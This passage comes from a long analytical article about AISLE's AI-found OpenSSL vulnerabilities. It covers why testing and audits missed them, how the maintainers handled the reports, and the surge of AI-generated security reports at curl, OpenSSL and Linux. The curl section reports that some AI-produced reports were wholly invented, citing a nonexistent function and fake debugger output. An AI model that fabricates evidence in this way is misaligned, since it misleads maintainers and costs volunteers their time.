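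The Moderate flaw didn't have this protection. A PKCS#12 file that uses PBMAC1 might specify a 32-byte key, a length stored in a single byte. A fuzzer could change that byte to 127, and OpenSSL would write 127 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. A fuzzer would very likely have found this flaw quickly if it had started from one ordinary PBMAC1 file and run a test program that checked the file's authentication code. This may help explain why Hamza of Metadust found the same mistake about a month after AISLE, though Hamza's method isn't public.

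Some of the flaws appear only under conditions that tests often don't create. The line-buffering filter overflows only if the next stage accepts just part of the data, which hardly ever happens when a test writes to an ordinary file or to memory. Certificate compression works only if OpenSSL was built with a compression library. The OCB flaw appears only with hardware acceleration, which most current PCs have but some testing setups switch off.

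OpenSSL had run into the same difficulty before. Version 3.0.4 contained a critical buffer overflow in its code for RSA, a common encryption and signature method, but the bug appeared only on processors with AVX-512 instructions. OpenSSL's automatic tests caught it only on machines with such a processor, and the developers apparently dismissed the occasional failures as noise. This account comes from *The State of OpenSSL for pyca/cryptography* (Kehrer and Gaynor, 2026), which recommends an Intel emulator that lets developers run the same test with and without AVX-512. BoringSSL's list of OpenSSL's April 2026 flaws includes another one confined to AVX-512 processors, a read outside a buffer.

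### Static analysis and human review

A static analyser is a program that looks for mistakes in source code without running it, so it needs neither a test program nor a crash. AISLE says that traditional static analysis finds some types of flaw but struggles with complex logic errors and problems that depend on timing. That's true in general, but it doesn't explain the January flaws very well, because none of the twelve depends on timing and most are missing checks of a length, a type or a pointer, which static analysers typically look for.

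Analysers probably missed these flaws because finding them requires knowing details of OpenSSL's code. The rule that a programmer must check the type label before using an ASN.1 value is OpenSSL's own, not a rule of the C language, so a general tool would not normally enforce it. In the CMS flaw, the code set a maximum length, but an analyser would have had to follow two calls to a helper function to detect that the maximum applied only to the first. A tool that warns about every uncertain case will produce so many false alarms that developers stop reading them, while one that warns more selectively will miss cases like these. Language models have an advantage here because they can often infer a project's unwritten rules from its names, comments and surrounding code.

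Static analysis had already led to a fix in a copy of *pk7_doit.c*, the file that contains CVE-2026-22796. The copy belongs to LibreSSL, a version of OpenSSL that the developers of the OpenBSD operating system have maintained separately since 2014. They credited the commercial analyser Coverity in the file's log for a fix in July 2015.

Developers also changed this file 45 times between December 1998 and May 2002, according to OpenSSL's log, and many of the changes were bug fixes. In May 1999 Henson wrote of one set of repairs that "the stuff was broken to begin with". Later that day Henson reported that the code could now exchange encrypted messages with Netscape Messenger, an e-mail program of the time. This was a sensible test, but the messages a normal e-mail program produces always contain a hash of the right type.

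Developers came closest to finding the type confusion (CVE-2026-22796) in March 2015, after Michal Zalewski, a Google researcher who had also written the popular fuzzer AFL, reported that PKCS#7 data with a missing part could crash OpenSSL (CVE-2015-0289). The patch changed the file that Young had first written. Its author added missing checks to the functions that handle untrusted data, including those for decryption and verification, and noted that the remaining low-level functions needed further work. Henson reviewed the patch. The type confusion is in signature verification, one of the areas the patch was meant to cover, and it similarly lets a malformed message crash the program. But they were looking for absent content, and the hash in CVE-2026-22796 is present with the wrong type. People who review code after a bug report tend to look for that same bug, which in this case left a similar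 one in place for almost eleven more years.

Formal audits had focused on other parts of OpenSSL. The best-known one, which the consultancy NCC Group began in 2015 with money raised after Heartbleed, concentrated on the TLS code, memory management and the main encryption algorithms. In 2018 the French company Quarkslab audited version 1.1.1, mainly its new support for TLS 1.3 and its random number generator. These were reasonable priorities for a few weeks of expensive work, because anyone on the internet can send data to a TLS server, but they left much less time for PKCS#12 files and timestamps. Both audits also took place before OpenSSL 3.0 came out, so neither could have found the five flaws that exist only in 3.x.

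AISLE says the flaws were missed because human reviewers lack the time and attention for so much code, whereas an automatic system can examine unusual cases continuously. This seems broadly right for rarely used features. It's less convincing for the CMS overflow, where the faulty function is short and anyone who reads the two calls side by side can see the mistake. OpenSSL requires developers other than the author to review a change before it is accepted. The reviewers presumably saw a maximum length in the code and assumed that it worked.

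Someone may also have found the flaws earlier without reporting them, since a person who finds a flaw and keeps quiet leaves no public record. One of Schneier's readers suggested that Google had found some of them and passed them to US intelligence agencies, but the reader gave no evidence, and no such explanation is needed.

### Criticism of OpenSSL's code and testing

Some readers of Fort's post concluded instead that OpenSSL is an unusually weak codebase and that AISLE had picked an easy target with a famous name. Recent criticism of OpenSSL by Paul Kehrer and Alex Gaynor supported this view. They maintain *cryptography*, the standard Python library for encryption, which has relied on OpenSSL for 12 years. They published their criticism on 14 January 2026, thirteen days before the release, so they can't have shaped it to fit the twelve flaws.

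Kehrer and Gaynor say OpenSSL was neglected before Heartbleed and improved greatly afterwards, gaining proper code review, automatic tests and fuzzing. They think version 3, released in 2021, then made the library worse. It introduced "providers", a system that lets outside code replace any algorithm while a program is running. They say this slowed the library, and that the developers then added caches and complicated memory management to recover some of the speed, which brought new bugs. Many source files now also pass through a custom preprocessor before they become ordinary C, and Kehrer and Gaynor call reading the source code "miserable". One operation with ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method of agreeing on keys, takes 37 lines of code and six calls that can fail in OpenSSL, compared with 19 lines and three such calls in BoringSSL.

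Code that is hard to read is hard to review, which could help explain why people overlooked the flaws, but it can't explain how most of them got there. Seven of the twelve predate version 3. The other five came with new features, such as QUIC and certificate compression, and none has an obvious connection to the provider system.

The complaints about testing fit the missed flaws better. While developing version 3.0, OpenSSL published 19 preliminary versions over 16 months and relied heavily on users to report what had broken. Its developers often fixed bugs without adding tests to catch them if they returned. On the day Kehrer and Gaynor prepared slides for a talk on the subject, five of the ten most recent changes to OpenSSL had failing tests. Developers who see failures every day learn to ignore them, as apparently happened with the RSA overflow. Gaynor said on Open Source Security that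 formats such as PKCS#7 are ideal for testing because they are self-contained and well documented, and that there is no reason not to test them thoroughly.

In their slides for *The Python Cryptographic Authority's OpenSSL Experience*, Gaynor and Kehrer propose measuring the combined coverage of all of OpenSSL's test runs, which is the share of the code that the tests run, and requiring a certain level. This would have pointed to functions that no test called, but finding the other mistakes takes tests with deliberately wrong input. A test with an ordinary 12-byte IV runs the faulty lines in the CMS function, which then count as covered. Coverage is even less help when the flaw is a missing check, because there is no line to show as untested.

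Kehrer and Gaynor also criticise OpenSSL for not moving towards a memory-safe language. They have moved nearly all of their own library's parsing to Rust, a language that checks memory use, and say this spared them several OpenSSL vulnerabilities. Nine of the twelve January flaws are memory errors. Safe Rust would have prevented the overflows and type confusions, though a program might have stopped with an error instead. It would not have prevented the truncated signatures, the unencrypted bytes or the missing limit on compressed certificates.

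According to Kehrer and Gaynor, OpenSSL's two organisations employ more software engineers than work full time on either BoringSSL or LibreSSL. A lack of money therefore does not explain why audits and fuzzing missed the flaws, at least not any more.

The OpenSSL Foundation had invited the two to give the talk at the project's conference in Prague in October 2025, knowing that it would be critical, and several OpenSSL developers attended. Kehrer said on the podcast that Matt Caswell, who leads the foundation, was very receptive, but that admitting faults doesn't excuse a project from changing. OpenSSL's developers had responded years earlier to the complaint that loading certain keys had become five to eight times slower. They said that they expected some loss of speed in version 3 and that users should not expect the old speed to return. They later reduced the slowdown to a factor of three.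 Kehrer thinks people have focused too much on speed, which is only a symptom of the complexity.

### BoringSSL's clean record

The most striking argument that OpenSSL is weak is that none of the twelve flaws affects BoringSSL, which Google split off from OpenSSL in 2014. A list published by BoringSSL's developers confirms this, but the argument depends on why BoringSSL was unaffected. The developers say that eight of the flaws entered OpenSSL after the split, and that they had removed the code behind the other four when they made their copy. They are wrong about one of the eight, CVE-2026-22796, which was in OpenSSL by 1999. BoringSSL avoided it because its developers had deleted the whole PKCS#7 module that contained it.

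So BoringSSL avoided most of these flaws by having fewer features. This improves security because it leaves less code to attack, but not everyone can benefit from it. A program that has to decrypt CMS messages can't use a library without CMS, and Google doesn't promise outside users that BoringSSL's functions will stay the same from one version to the next.

A fairer comparison would use features that both libraries have. The twelve flaws involve only a few such features, and BoringSSL does well on them. Its developers wrote their own code for compressed certificates, which avoids the OpenSSL flaw, and a small PKCS#12 implementation with none of OpenSSL's four PKCS#12 flaws.

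The later advisories of 2026 provide better evidence. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026) covers 18 flaws that OpenSSL published on 9 June, and again none affects BoringSSL. Eleven entered OpenSSL after the split, and BoringSSL's developers had removed the code containing another five. The remaining two were in shared code, and BoringSSL's developers had fixed them independently in 2017 and 2018.

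One of those two, CVE-2026-34180, is in the ASN.1 parser. BoringSSL's developers had judged this parser especially risky from the start of their project, because it mixed different integer types, handled data types carelessly, and checked buffer bounds in error-prone ways. They wrote a simpler parser and gradually moved their code to it. In 2017 they also limited the size of input the old parser would accept, which blocked this flaw about nine years before OpenSSL published it. They needed neither an AI system nor knowledge of this particular flaw to recognise a dangerous style of programming and reduce their dependence on it, and OpenSSL could have done the same.

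Even so, a list of OpenSSL's flaws is a poor measure of BoringSSL. Two libraries developed separately for more than a decade will have mostly different mistakes, so a list of BoringSSL's flaws might make OpenSSL look good too. A proper comparison would require running the same system on both with the same effort and publishing the results.

OpenSSL's weaknesses probably made AISLE's work easier, but other old and popular C programs also had plenty of undiscovered flaws. Besides its findings in curl and FreeBSD, AISLE announced six High or Critical CVEs in the video software FFmpeg in August 2026, including a 19-year-old stack overflow. A month later, it reported 16 CVEs in the network analyser Wireshark.

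## How the OpenSSL maintainers handled the reports

AISLE's researchers told OpenSSL about the twelve flaws privately over 17 weeks. The maintainers then had to prepare fixes for as many as seven branches.

### From first report to release

In the advisory, Mráz gives the date of every report and the author of every fix. The table shows the number of days from AISLE's first report to the release on 27 January 2026.

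| First report | Flaw | Days to release | Author of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | CVE-2025-11187 (PKCS#12 overflow) | 138 | Tomáš Mráz |
| 8 November 2025 | CVE-2025-66199 (certificate compression) | 80 | Tomas Dulka and Stanislav Fort (AISLE) |
| 1 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68160 (line-buffering filter) | 57 | Stanislav Fort (AISLE) and Neil Horman |
| 13 December 2025 | CVE-2025-15468 (QUIC) | 45 | Stanislav Fort (AISLE) |
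| 13 December 2025 | CVE-2025-15469 (`dgst` command) | 45 | Viktor Dukhovni |
| 14 December 2025 | CVE-2025-15467 (CMS overflow) | 44 | Igor Ustinov |
| 16 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69418 (OCB) | 42 | Stanislav Fort (AISLE) |
| 16 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69419 (PKCS#12 names) | 42 | Norbert Pocs |
| 16 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69420 (timestamps) | 42 | Bob Beck |
| 21 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69421 (PKCS#12 decryption) | 37 | Luigino Camastra (AISLE) |
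| 8 January 2026 | CVE-2026-22795 (PKCS#12 reading) | 19 | Bob Beck |
| 8 January 2026 | CVE-2026-22796 (PKCS#7 signatures) | 19 | Bob Beck |

Eight of the twelve reports arrived in December, and the median time from report to public disclosure was 43 days. OpenSSL held all the fixes for a single release, so this figure does not measure how long they took to write.

The maintainers took longest to release a fix for the PKCS#12 overflow, at 138 days. Its Moderate rating, which doesn't force an immediate release, explains some of the delay. Fort and Petr Šimeček also sent a follow-up report on 21 November. Mráz doesn't say what it added, but it may have been about the unchecked salt, since the CVE covers two mistakes. Even so, the delay is hard to reconcile with OpenSSL's policy, under which flaws should stay secret for "days and weeks, not months or years". The maintainers also had a reason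 to hurry, because they knew from 14 October that Hamza of Metadust, who was outside AISLE, had found the same flaw. They released the fix 105 days after that date.

OpenSSL released fixes for two type confusions only 19 days after Camastra reported them on 8 January. Camastra had reported the same mistake in the timestamp code three weeks earlier, and Beck fixed all three, so the January fixes probably required little new thought. If OpenSSL gave operating system makers the usual two weeks' notice, Beck had about five days to write them. Mráz's first posting of the advisory omitted these two flaws, perhaps because they were added to the release late.

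AISLE's staff wrote four of the fixes and shared a fifth with Horman. OpenSSL's own developers wrote the other seven.

AISLE says its reports contained complete steps to reproduce the flaw, an analysis of the cause and a proposed patch. It also says each proposed patch either went into OpenSSL directly or informed the final fix. The advisory supports this for five fixes, which it credits to AISLE's staff. Only the maintainers could say how much the proposals helped with the other seven.

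AISLE's six pre-release findings may include two from 2025 that Fort describes in AISLE's later post. One flaw could make the program free the same memory twice in OpenSSL's code for OCSP, a protocol for checking whether a certificate is still valid. The other could make it use memory it had already freed in RSA encryption. Fixing a flaw before release takes the maintainers far less work than handling a CVE, because they don't need an advisory, a secret release date or patches for old branches.

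### What the maintainers said about AISLE

Mráz said in January that OpenSSL appreciated "the high quality of the reports" and AISLE's cooperation on the fixes. Matt Caswell, executive director of the OpenSSL Foundation, praised AISLE's responsible disclosures and the quality of its engagement. AISLE published both statements. Its press release words Mráz's statement slightly differently, so someone evidently edited it.

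The maintainers then chose to use AISLE's system themselves, which is better evidence than their statements, because companies don't publish unenthusiastic quotations. AISLE describes the arrangement in a customer story about the Foundation. A maintainer who wants a second opinion on a proposed code change mentions @aisle-analyzer in a comment. The system examines the change and, if it finds a problem, explains it and suggests a fix. The maintainers then discuss the suggestion in the same public thread. In one such thread, Mráz called a suggestion valid but weighed an alternative.

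Caswell says in the customer story that using AISLE has increased the team's confidence in the code it ships, and Mráz compares the system to "a very fast colleague". Neither says how many of the system's suggestions are wrong. The Foundation also now has a stake in the relationship. Fort says that OpenSSL lists AISLE as an in-kind supporter, meaning that it provides services instead of money.

### Four hundred reports in a year

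Caswell has been less positive about AI reports in general. Caswell (2026) writes in *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, an opinion article for Infosecurity Magazine, that OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. It received a little over 400 in the twelve months to October 2026, and 43 of those led to a published CVE.

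Someone also had to read, understand and answer the other reports, and reproduce them where possible. Caswell says a report that turns out not to be a vulnerability takes about as much expert time as a real one. It can take more, because showing that a mistake can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

The OpenSSL Conference (2026) website gives a much higher figure, a 1,500% increase in incoming reports by April. If the starting point was nine reports a month, that would mean about 144, twice Caswell's highest number. The website seems to describe open-source cryptography projects in general, and it is meant to promote an event, so Caswell's figures are the better source for OpenSSL.

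The website says that the best tools now find important flaws with almost no false positives, but that most reports are noise. Some demonstrations don't work when a maintainer tries them, severity ratings tend to be either negligible or catastrophic, and twenty people may report the same finding. The OpenSSL team has about twenty people, including lawyers and support staff, and in April the OpenSSL Corporation was hiring someone just to coordinate security reports.

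Mráz also revised the project's security policy in June 2026. Among other changes, he asked reporters to send a separate e-mail for each issue. This makes sense if reporters now run a scanner and forward everything it finds, since a maintainer can't easily assign, rate and close ten unrelated issues in one thread.

The programme of OpenSSL's October 2026 conference included two talks on the subject. *The security response process of the OpenSSL library* (Mráz, 2026) covered the effect of AI-generated reports on that process. Pocs, who had fixed the flaw in PKCS#12 names, covered report statistics and ways to handle reports faster in *Re urgent eight critical 0 day vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Pocs, 2026).

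In June OpenSSL (2026) announced that anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution, such as a patch, must declare it and sign a new contributor agreement. The old agreement was written for contributors who were the authors of their work and could license the copyright, but in most countries nobody holds copyright in text written entirely by a machine. In its policy, OpenSSL also tells contributors not to submit AI output that they haven't read, understood and tested.

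Patches like the five that AISLE attributes to its system would now need a declaration of AI use, unless the AI's share was trivial. That should make it easier for outsiders to see how much AI contributes to OpenSSL's fixes. In the same announcement, OpenSSL credits AI models with discovering many of the vulnerabilities it had recently fixed. AISLE had no part in the announcement, so this confirms the general trend independently.

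### A report that OpenSSL did not count as a vulnerability

In 2026 the security team at Okta, which sells login services, reported an OpenSSL flaw that it named HollowByte. The maintainers fixed it but refused to call it a vulnerability, and their public explanation shows how they make such decisions.

When two computers set up a TLS connection, each message starts with a four-byte header that gives the message's type and length. OpenSSL used to reserve memory for the whole message as soon as it read the header. A stranger could send 11 bytes announcing a message of about 128 KB, then send nothing more, and the server would keep the memory reserved while it waited.

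Okta's account appears in full in Schaumann (2026), *OpenSSL "HollowByte" DoS via attacker-controlled memory allocation size in glibc*. On a machine with 1 GB of memory, the operating system shut down the web server after it was using 547 MB. On a machine with 16 GB, the attack occupied a quarter of the memory without reaching the limit on connections. Okta said the memory stayed occupied after the attacker left because the standard Linux memory allocator keeps released memory for later use. An attacker could make memory use keep climbing by varying the announced lengths, which would stop the allocator from reusing the released memory.

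OpenSSL's *On the "HollowByte" denial-of-service report* (2026) accepts that the behaviour was real but attributes the outages mainly to stalled connections that keep a server's workers waiting, rather than to memory use. No connection could reserve more than about 128 KB. In OpenSSL's tests, memory use stayed high after an attack, as Okta had said, but it levelled off and later connections reused the memory, even when the lengths varied. An attacker can cause the outages without announcing a large message, and administrators can prevent them with time limits and caps on connections.

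The two sets of tests conflict less than they seem to. Memory use can level off and still be too high for a small server, and OpenSSL notes that Okta's crash happened on a machine with little memory.

OpenSSL handled the HollowByte report as a "bug or hardening" fix, without a CVE. It contrasted HollowByte with CVE-2026-34183, a Moderate flaw in QUIC fixed in the same set of releases. An attacker could use the QUIC flaw to make memory use grow without limit, and no application setting could prevent it. HollowByte's memory use had a fixed limit per connection, and ordinary server settings could contain it.

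This is a reasonable distinction, but OpenSSL had not always drawn it. The certificate compression flaw that AISLE reported in November 2025 got a CVE, even though its memory use was also capped, at about 22 MiB per connection, and users could switch the feature off. The cases differ in that this flaw let a connection tie up about 175 times as much memory and bypassed a limit that the administrator may have set. But if AISLE had reported it half a year later, the maintainers might well have treated it as hardening, and the January release would have had eleven CVEs.

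People also use CVEs to decide which fixes to install. Jan Schaumann pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that people who copy only security fixes into their own versions of OpenSSL could have missed the HollowByte fix. The maintainers knew about this problem. In March, Viktor Dukhovni had written in the discussion of Mráz's advisory on CVE-2026-2673 that the flaw affected basically nobody and had a CVE only so that Linux distributions would not skip the fix. The same reasoning would have justified a CVE for HollowByte.

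Okta complained that OpenSSL had fixed the flaw silently. OpenSSL rejected this because its developers had done all the work in public. But it admitted that people who follow advisories and changelogs had no clear signal of the fix, and later added it to the changelogs. Refusing the CVE was defensible, but leaving the fix out of the changelogs was a mistake that made a small problem look like a cover-up.

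The fix was simple. OpenSSL now reserves memory in steps of at most 16 KB as the data arrives. In its test with messages declared as large, this roughly halved the peak memory use of each server process, from 102 to 53 MB. The explanation took far more work, since the maintainers tested patched and unpatched versions, answered the press and defended the rating in public. That fits Caswell's remark that it can take more effort to show that something isn't a vulnerability.

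### Curl's flood of reports

The curl project had much worse trouble with AI reports than OpenSSL has described. It used to pay for vulnerability reports, from $500 for a Low flaw to $10,000 for a Critical one. According to coverage of a talk by curl's Daniel Stenberg in LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, about one report in six used to identify a real security flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did.

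Many of the bad reports were entirely made up. Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk in October, describes one in which the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output was fake. A volunteer still had to check all of this before rejecting the report. Curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports.

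The curl project returned to HackerOne in March, without the payments, because GitHub had not worked well for private reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were by then arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, that nearly all showed signs of AI use, and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Many more described ordinary bugs. Invented reports had almost disappeared, but Stenberg now had far more sound ones to read. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April, he said he was spending hours a day on them.

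Ending the payments probably drove away some people who had been gambling on a reward. It can't be the whole explanation, because when Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects said they were seeing the same trend. Better AI models are more likely to be the main cause.

AISLE was one of the finders during this period, and curl published AISLE's audit report on 14 October 2026. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits AISLE with 35 CVEs in about a year, more than any other person or group has found in curl. AISLE attributes 24 of them to the audit. Its staff have also contributed several dozen code changes, and Stenberg reports "nothing but positive experiences" with the company. This is stronger praise than OpenSSL's statements, because Stenberg published it on a personal blog and is usually quick to complain about bad reports.

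Three weeks later curl had a different experience with Anthropic. The project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects with its own AI. On 5 November the curl team received a single e-mail with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and another 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of Low severity.
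- 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 was completely wrong, and the proposed change would have created the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something worth fixing, which is an excellent result for finding bugs but a poor one for finding vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reports were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

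The comparison with AISLE isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because Anthropic's scanner was searching code from which AISLE and others had just removed dozens of flaws, and curl had raised its threshold for rating a flaw Low severity. Nobody has published how many reports AISLE's audit took to produce its 24 CVEs.

| Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| curl, before the AI reports | About 17% (one in six) |
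| curl, shortly before the bounty closed | About 3–5% |
| curl, spring 2026 | 15–16% |
| curl, Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% (5 of 45) |
| OpenSSL, twelve months to October 2026 | About 11% (43 of just over 400) |

OpenSSL's rate is lower than curl's spring rate, but the two projects may count reports differently. OpenSSL publishes only one CVE for a flaw even if five people report it, and Caswell's total includes duplicates if the project logged each e-mail separately.

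### Useful reports, costly reports and who pays for the checking

Duplicate reports are a particular problem for Linux. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said the list got two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by April 2026, according to Willison. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day, two people would report the same bug. In May, Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the duplicates, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He told people who find bugs with AI to assume that somebody else has found them too, and to add something of their own, such as a patch.

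For curl, however, a supplied patch saves only a small part of the work. According to Stenberg's slides, each curl issue takes hours to days, nearly all of it spent understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. In the Anthropic batch, a few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Fort, by contrast, argues that writing a patch OpenSSL's maintainers will accept is a separate and difficult task. Both may be right about their own projects, since a fix for OpenSSL may have to work in seven branches, while curl normally fixes a flaw in its next release.

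Maintainers mainly need to know whether an attacker could actually use the mistake, so a report that shows this saves them the most time. A working demonstration helps a great deal, and GitHub now requires one from people who report flaws in its own products. But a demonstration of a crash doesn't establish whether an attacker's data can reach the faulty function in a real program. Stenberg thinks AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at working this out. Calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability makes extra work for the team, who then have to assess it as a security issue before anyone can fix it.

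Long reports also take more work to handle. In October, Stenberg (2026, *ignore the slop*) called AI reports "typically accurate and correct" but much too wordy. In November, he wrote that people still write more concise reports.

AISLE's January reports seem to have done well by most of these standards. The maintainers accepted at least twelve of them as vulnerabilities, and AISLE's staff had checked the findings before sending them. AISLE could afford these checks because accepted reports bring it customers. The maintainers still had to repeat the check, since they can't rely on a reporter's assessment when they rate a flaw.

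Filippo Valsorda, a former leader of the security team for the programming language Go, doubts that outside reports still deserve special treatment. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that maintainers used to owe reporters a prompt answer because reporters brought rare knowledge, but maintainers can now run the same AI models themselves. They lack the time to work out which findings are real, and an outsider can't help with that unless the maintainers already trust them. On this view, AISLE's main gain from its accepted reports was the maintainers' trust, which a newcomer with an equally good scanner would not have.

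Checking is also far more expensive than scanning. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, excluding any fixes. The arithmetic is sound at about $72 for an hour of an engineer's time, though Contrast Security profits from the idea that cheap scans cost more in the end.

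The person who runs a scan pays much less than the project that receives the findings. Other reporters are affected too. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, told Help Net Security that organisations now take much longer to deal with legitimate reports, which discourages good researchers. Caswell wants the businesses that depend on OpenSSL to fund more of the work, and points to Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which already supports the OpenSSL Foundation.

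Maintainers can't stop reading reports, because, as Stenberg argues, ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed no matter how someone found it. But they can decide which scans to invite. Two weeks after Anthropic's e-mail, with eleven of the reported bugs still open, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part in the free service if the findings stayed so trivial.

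## AISLE's share of OpenSSL findings from 2025 to late 2026

AISLE reported every flaw that OpenSSL published in January 2026, but only two of the 18 in June and none of the 11 in August. By then many other people were searching the library for flaws, some of them with AI. The table shows the number of credits in each advisory since AISLE's first findings.

| Advisory | CVEs | Highest severity | Credit AISLE | Credit AISLE alone | Other finders with stated or likely AI use |
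|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | Moderate | 3 | 3 | None |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | High | 12 | 11 | None |
| 13 March 2026 | 1 | Low | 0 | 0 | None |
| 7 April 2026 | 7 | Moderate | 5 | 2 | Anthropic (likely) |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | High | 2 | 1 | Calif.io with Claude (stated), Anthropic (likely) |
| 5 August 2026 | 1 | Low | 0 | 0 | None |
| 13 August 2026 | 1 | Low | 0 | 0 | Trail of Bits with OpenAI (stated) |
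| 25 August 2026 | 9 | Moderate | 0 | 0 | Trail of Bits with OpenAI (stated) |
| 29 September 2026 | 14 | High | – | – | – |
| 17 November to 1 December 2026 | 16 | Moderate | – | – | – |

Up to 25 August, OpenSSL credited AISLE with finding 22 of 52 flaws, and credited AISLE alone for 17 of those 22. One of the 22 was rated High, four Moderate and 17 Low.

The dashes mark releases for which news reports and government notices don't give a full list of finders, so AISLE may have found some of the flaws. For the 29 September release, the Japanese SIOS Security Blog (2026) lists one High, one Moderate and twelve Low flaws. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) names Laurent Gaffie of Secorizon as the finder of the High flaw.

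The last row combines several announcements. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a French government notice, lists three flaws from 17 November. 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026) reports that OpenSSL announced four more on 24 November, and that the fix for one of them completed a faulty fix from September. The fixed versions were due on 1 December. A list SIOS published on 2 December, Japanese time, has 16 flaws, including the three from 17 November and almost certainly the four from 24 November, which would leave nine new ones.

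### The three flaws of September 2025

AISLE's system found its first three OpenSSL vulnerabilities between 9 and 16 August 2025, and OpenSSL published them on 30 September.

CVE-2025-9230, rated Moderate, was in the code that decrypts password-protected CMS messages. After decrypting the block that contains the message key, OpenSSL reads the key's length from the block and copies that many bytes. The first four bytes hold the length and check data, so a 20-byte block has room for a 16-byte key. OpenSSL should have added 4 to the stated length before comparing it with the block's size, but it subtracted 4, so it accepted lengths up to 24 for a 20-byte block. The copy could then read and write a few bytes outside its buffers. The mistake dated from late 2009.

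CVE-2025-9231, also rated Moderate, was a timing leak in signatures made with SM2, a Chinese standard, on 64-bit ARM processors. One step of the calculation took longer for some secret values than for others. An attacker who timed many signatures precisely enough could in theory work out the private key. OpenSSL doesn't support SM2 certificates in TLS by default, so only systems with custom additions were exposed.

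The Low-rated flaw, CVE-2025-9232, could crash a program that used OpenSSL's small built-in web client if the web address contained an IPv6 address and the `no_proxy` setting was in use. OpenSSL had left out the zero byte that marks the end of a string, and a one-line change fixed it.

AISLE announced these as three of the four OpenSSL vulnerabilities of 2025. OpenSSL had published the fourth, CVE-2025-4575, the flaw in the certificate command, earlier in the year. In a later post, AISLE wrote of "three of four CVEs in September 2025", which is slightly wrong because the September advisory had only three, all AISLE's.

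AISLE also says that OpenSSL accepted its fixes for ten of its first 20 findings. That number matches the credits if it includes all three September fixes. But by AISLE's earlier account, OpenSSL used only the one-line fix of those three directly. It rewrote the first patch for clarity and adopted the approach of the second.

### What "twelve of twelve" measures

AISLE is credited with all twelve of the January vulnerabilities, but someone else also reported one of them. Mráz records that Hamza of Metadust reported the PKCS#12 overflow (CVE-2025-11187) on 14 October 2025, 33 days after AISLE's Fort. OpenSSL would therefore have learned of that flaw without AISLE. No second reporter is known for the other eleven.

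The count of twelve also depended on which flaws the maintainers included in the January release. AISLE reported another flaw, CVE-2026-28386, on 6 January, two days before it reported the last two type confusions. OpenSSL included the type confusions in the January release but left CVE-2026-28386 until April. If OpenSSL had included it in January, AISLE's share would have been thirteen of thirteen. If an OpenSSL developer had found the Low-severity flaw of 13 March two months earlier, AISLE's share might have been twelve of thirteen.

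Later releases have the same problem. OpenSSL announced the March flaw separately but fixed it in the same versions as the seven April flaws, so AISLE's April share could be five of seven or five of eight. In August, OpenSSL announced eleven flaws in three advisories but fixed them all in one set of releases.

A finder's share also depends heavily on who else is looking. If only one team reports publishable flaws in a library, its share is 100% whether it found most of the library's flaws or very few. AISLE's share fell from 100% in January to 11% in June, but this alone doesn't mean that its system got worse, because the June release contained more than twice as many flaws as any other release AISLE had appeared in, except January's.

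Other finders soon showed how much was left. According to OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities, 24 of the 25 flaws published in April and June were already in version 3.6.0, which was public while AISLE was doing the work for the January release. AISLE reported seven of those 24 itself. Several of the rest were very close to its earlier findings:

- In January OpenSSL began to reject PKCS#12 files with a PBMAC1 key longer than 64 bytes, but it still accepted a key of one byte. An attacker who didn't know the password could guess such a key with a chance of 1 in 256 and get a service to accept a forged certificate and private key. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported this on 2 March as CVE-2026-34181.
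- The function with AISLE's very first OpenSSL flaw, from September 2025, could also read a few bytes past a buffer if the sender of a message chose an unsuitable cipher. Bhabani Sankar Das reported this in May 2026 as CVE-2026-9076.
- CVE-2026-45447, the High flaw of June, is in the verification of PKCS#7 signatures, where AISLE had found a type confusion in January. It affects every branch back to 1.0.2.

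These flaws may have been easier to find because AISLE had drawn attention to the code around them. But AISLE's system had evidently examined at least some of this code and either missed the flaws or never reported them. "Twelve of twelve" is therefore a poor measure of the fraction of OpenSSL's flaws that the system can find.

### Thirteen of fourteen, and the yearly totals

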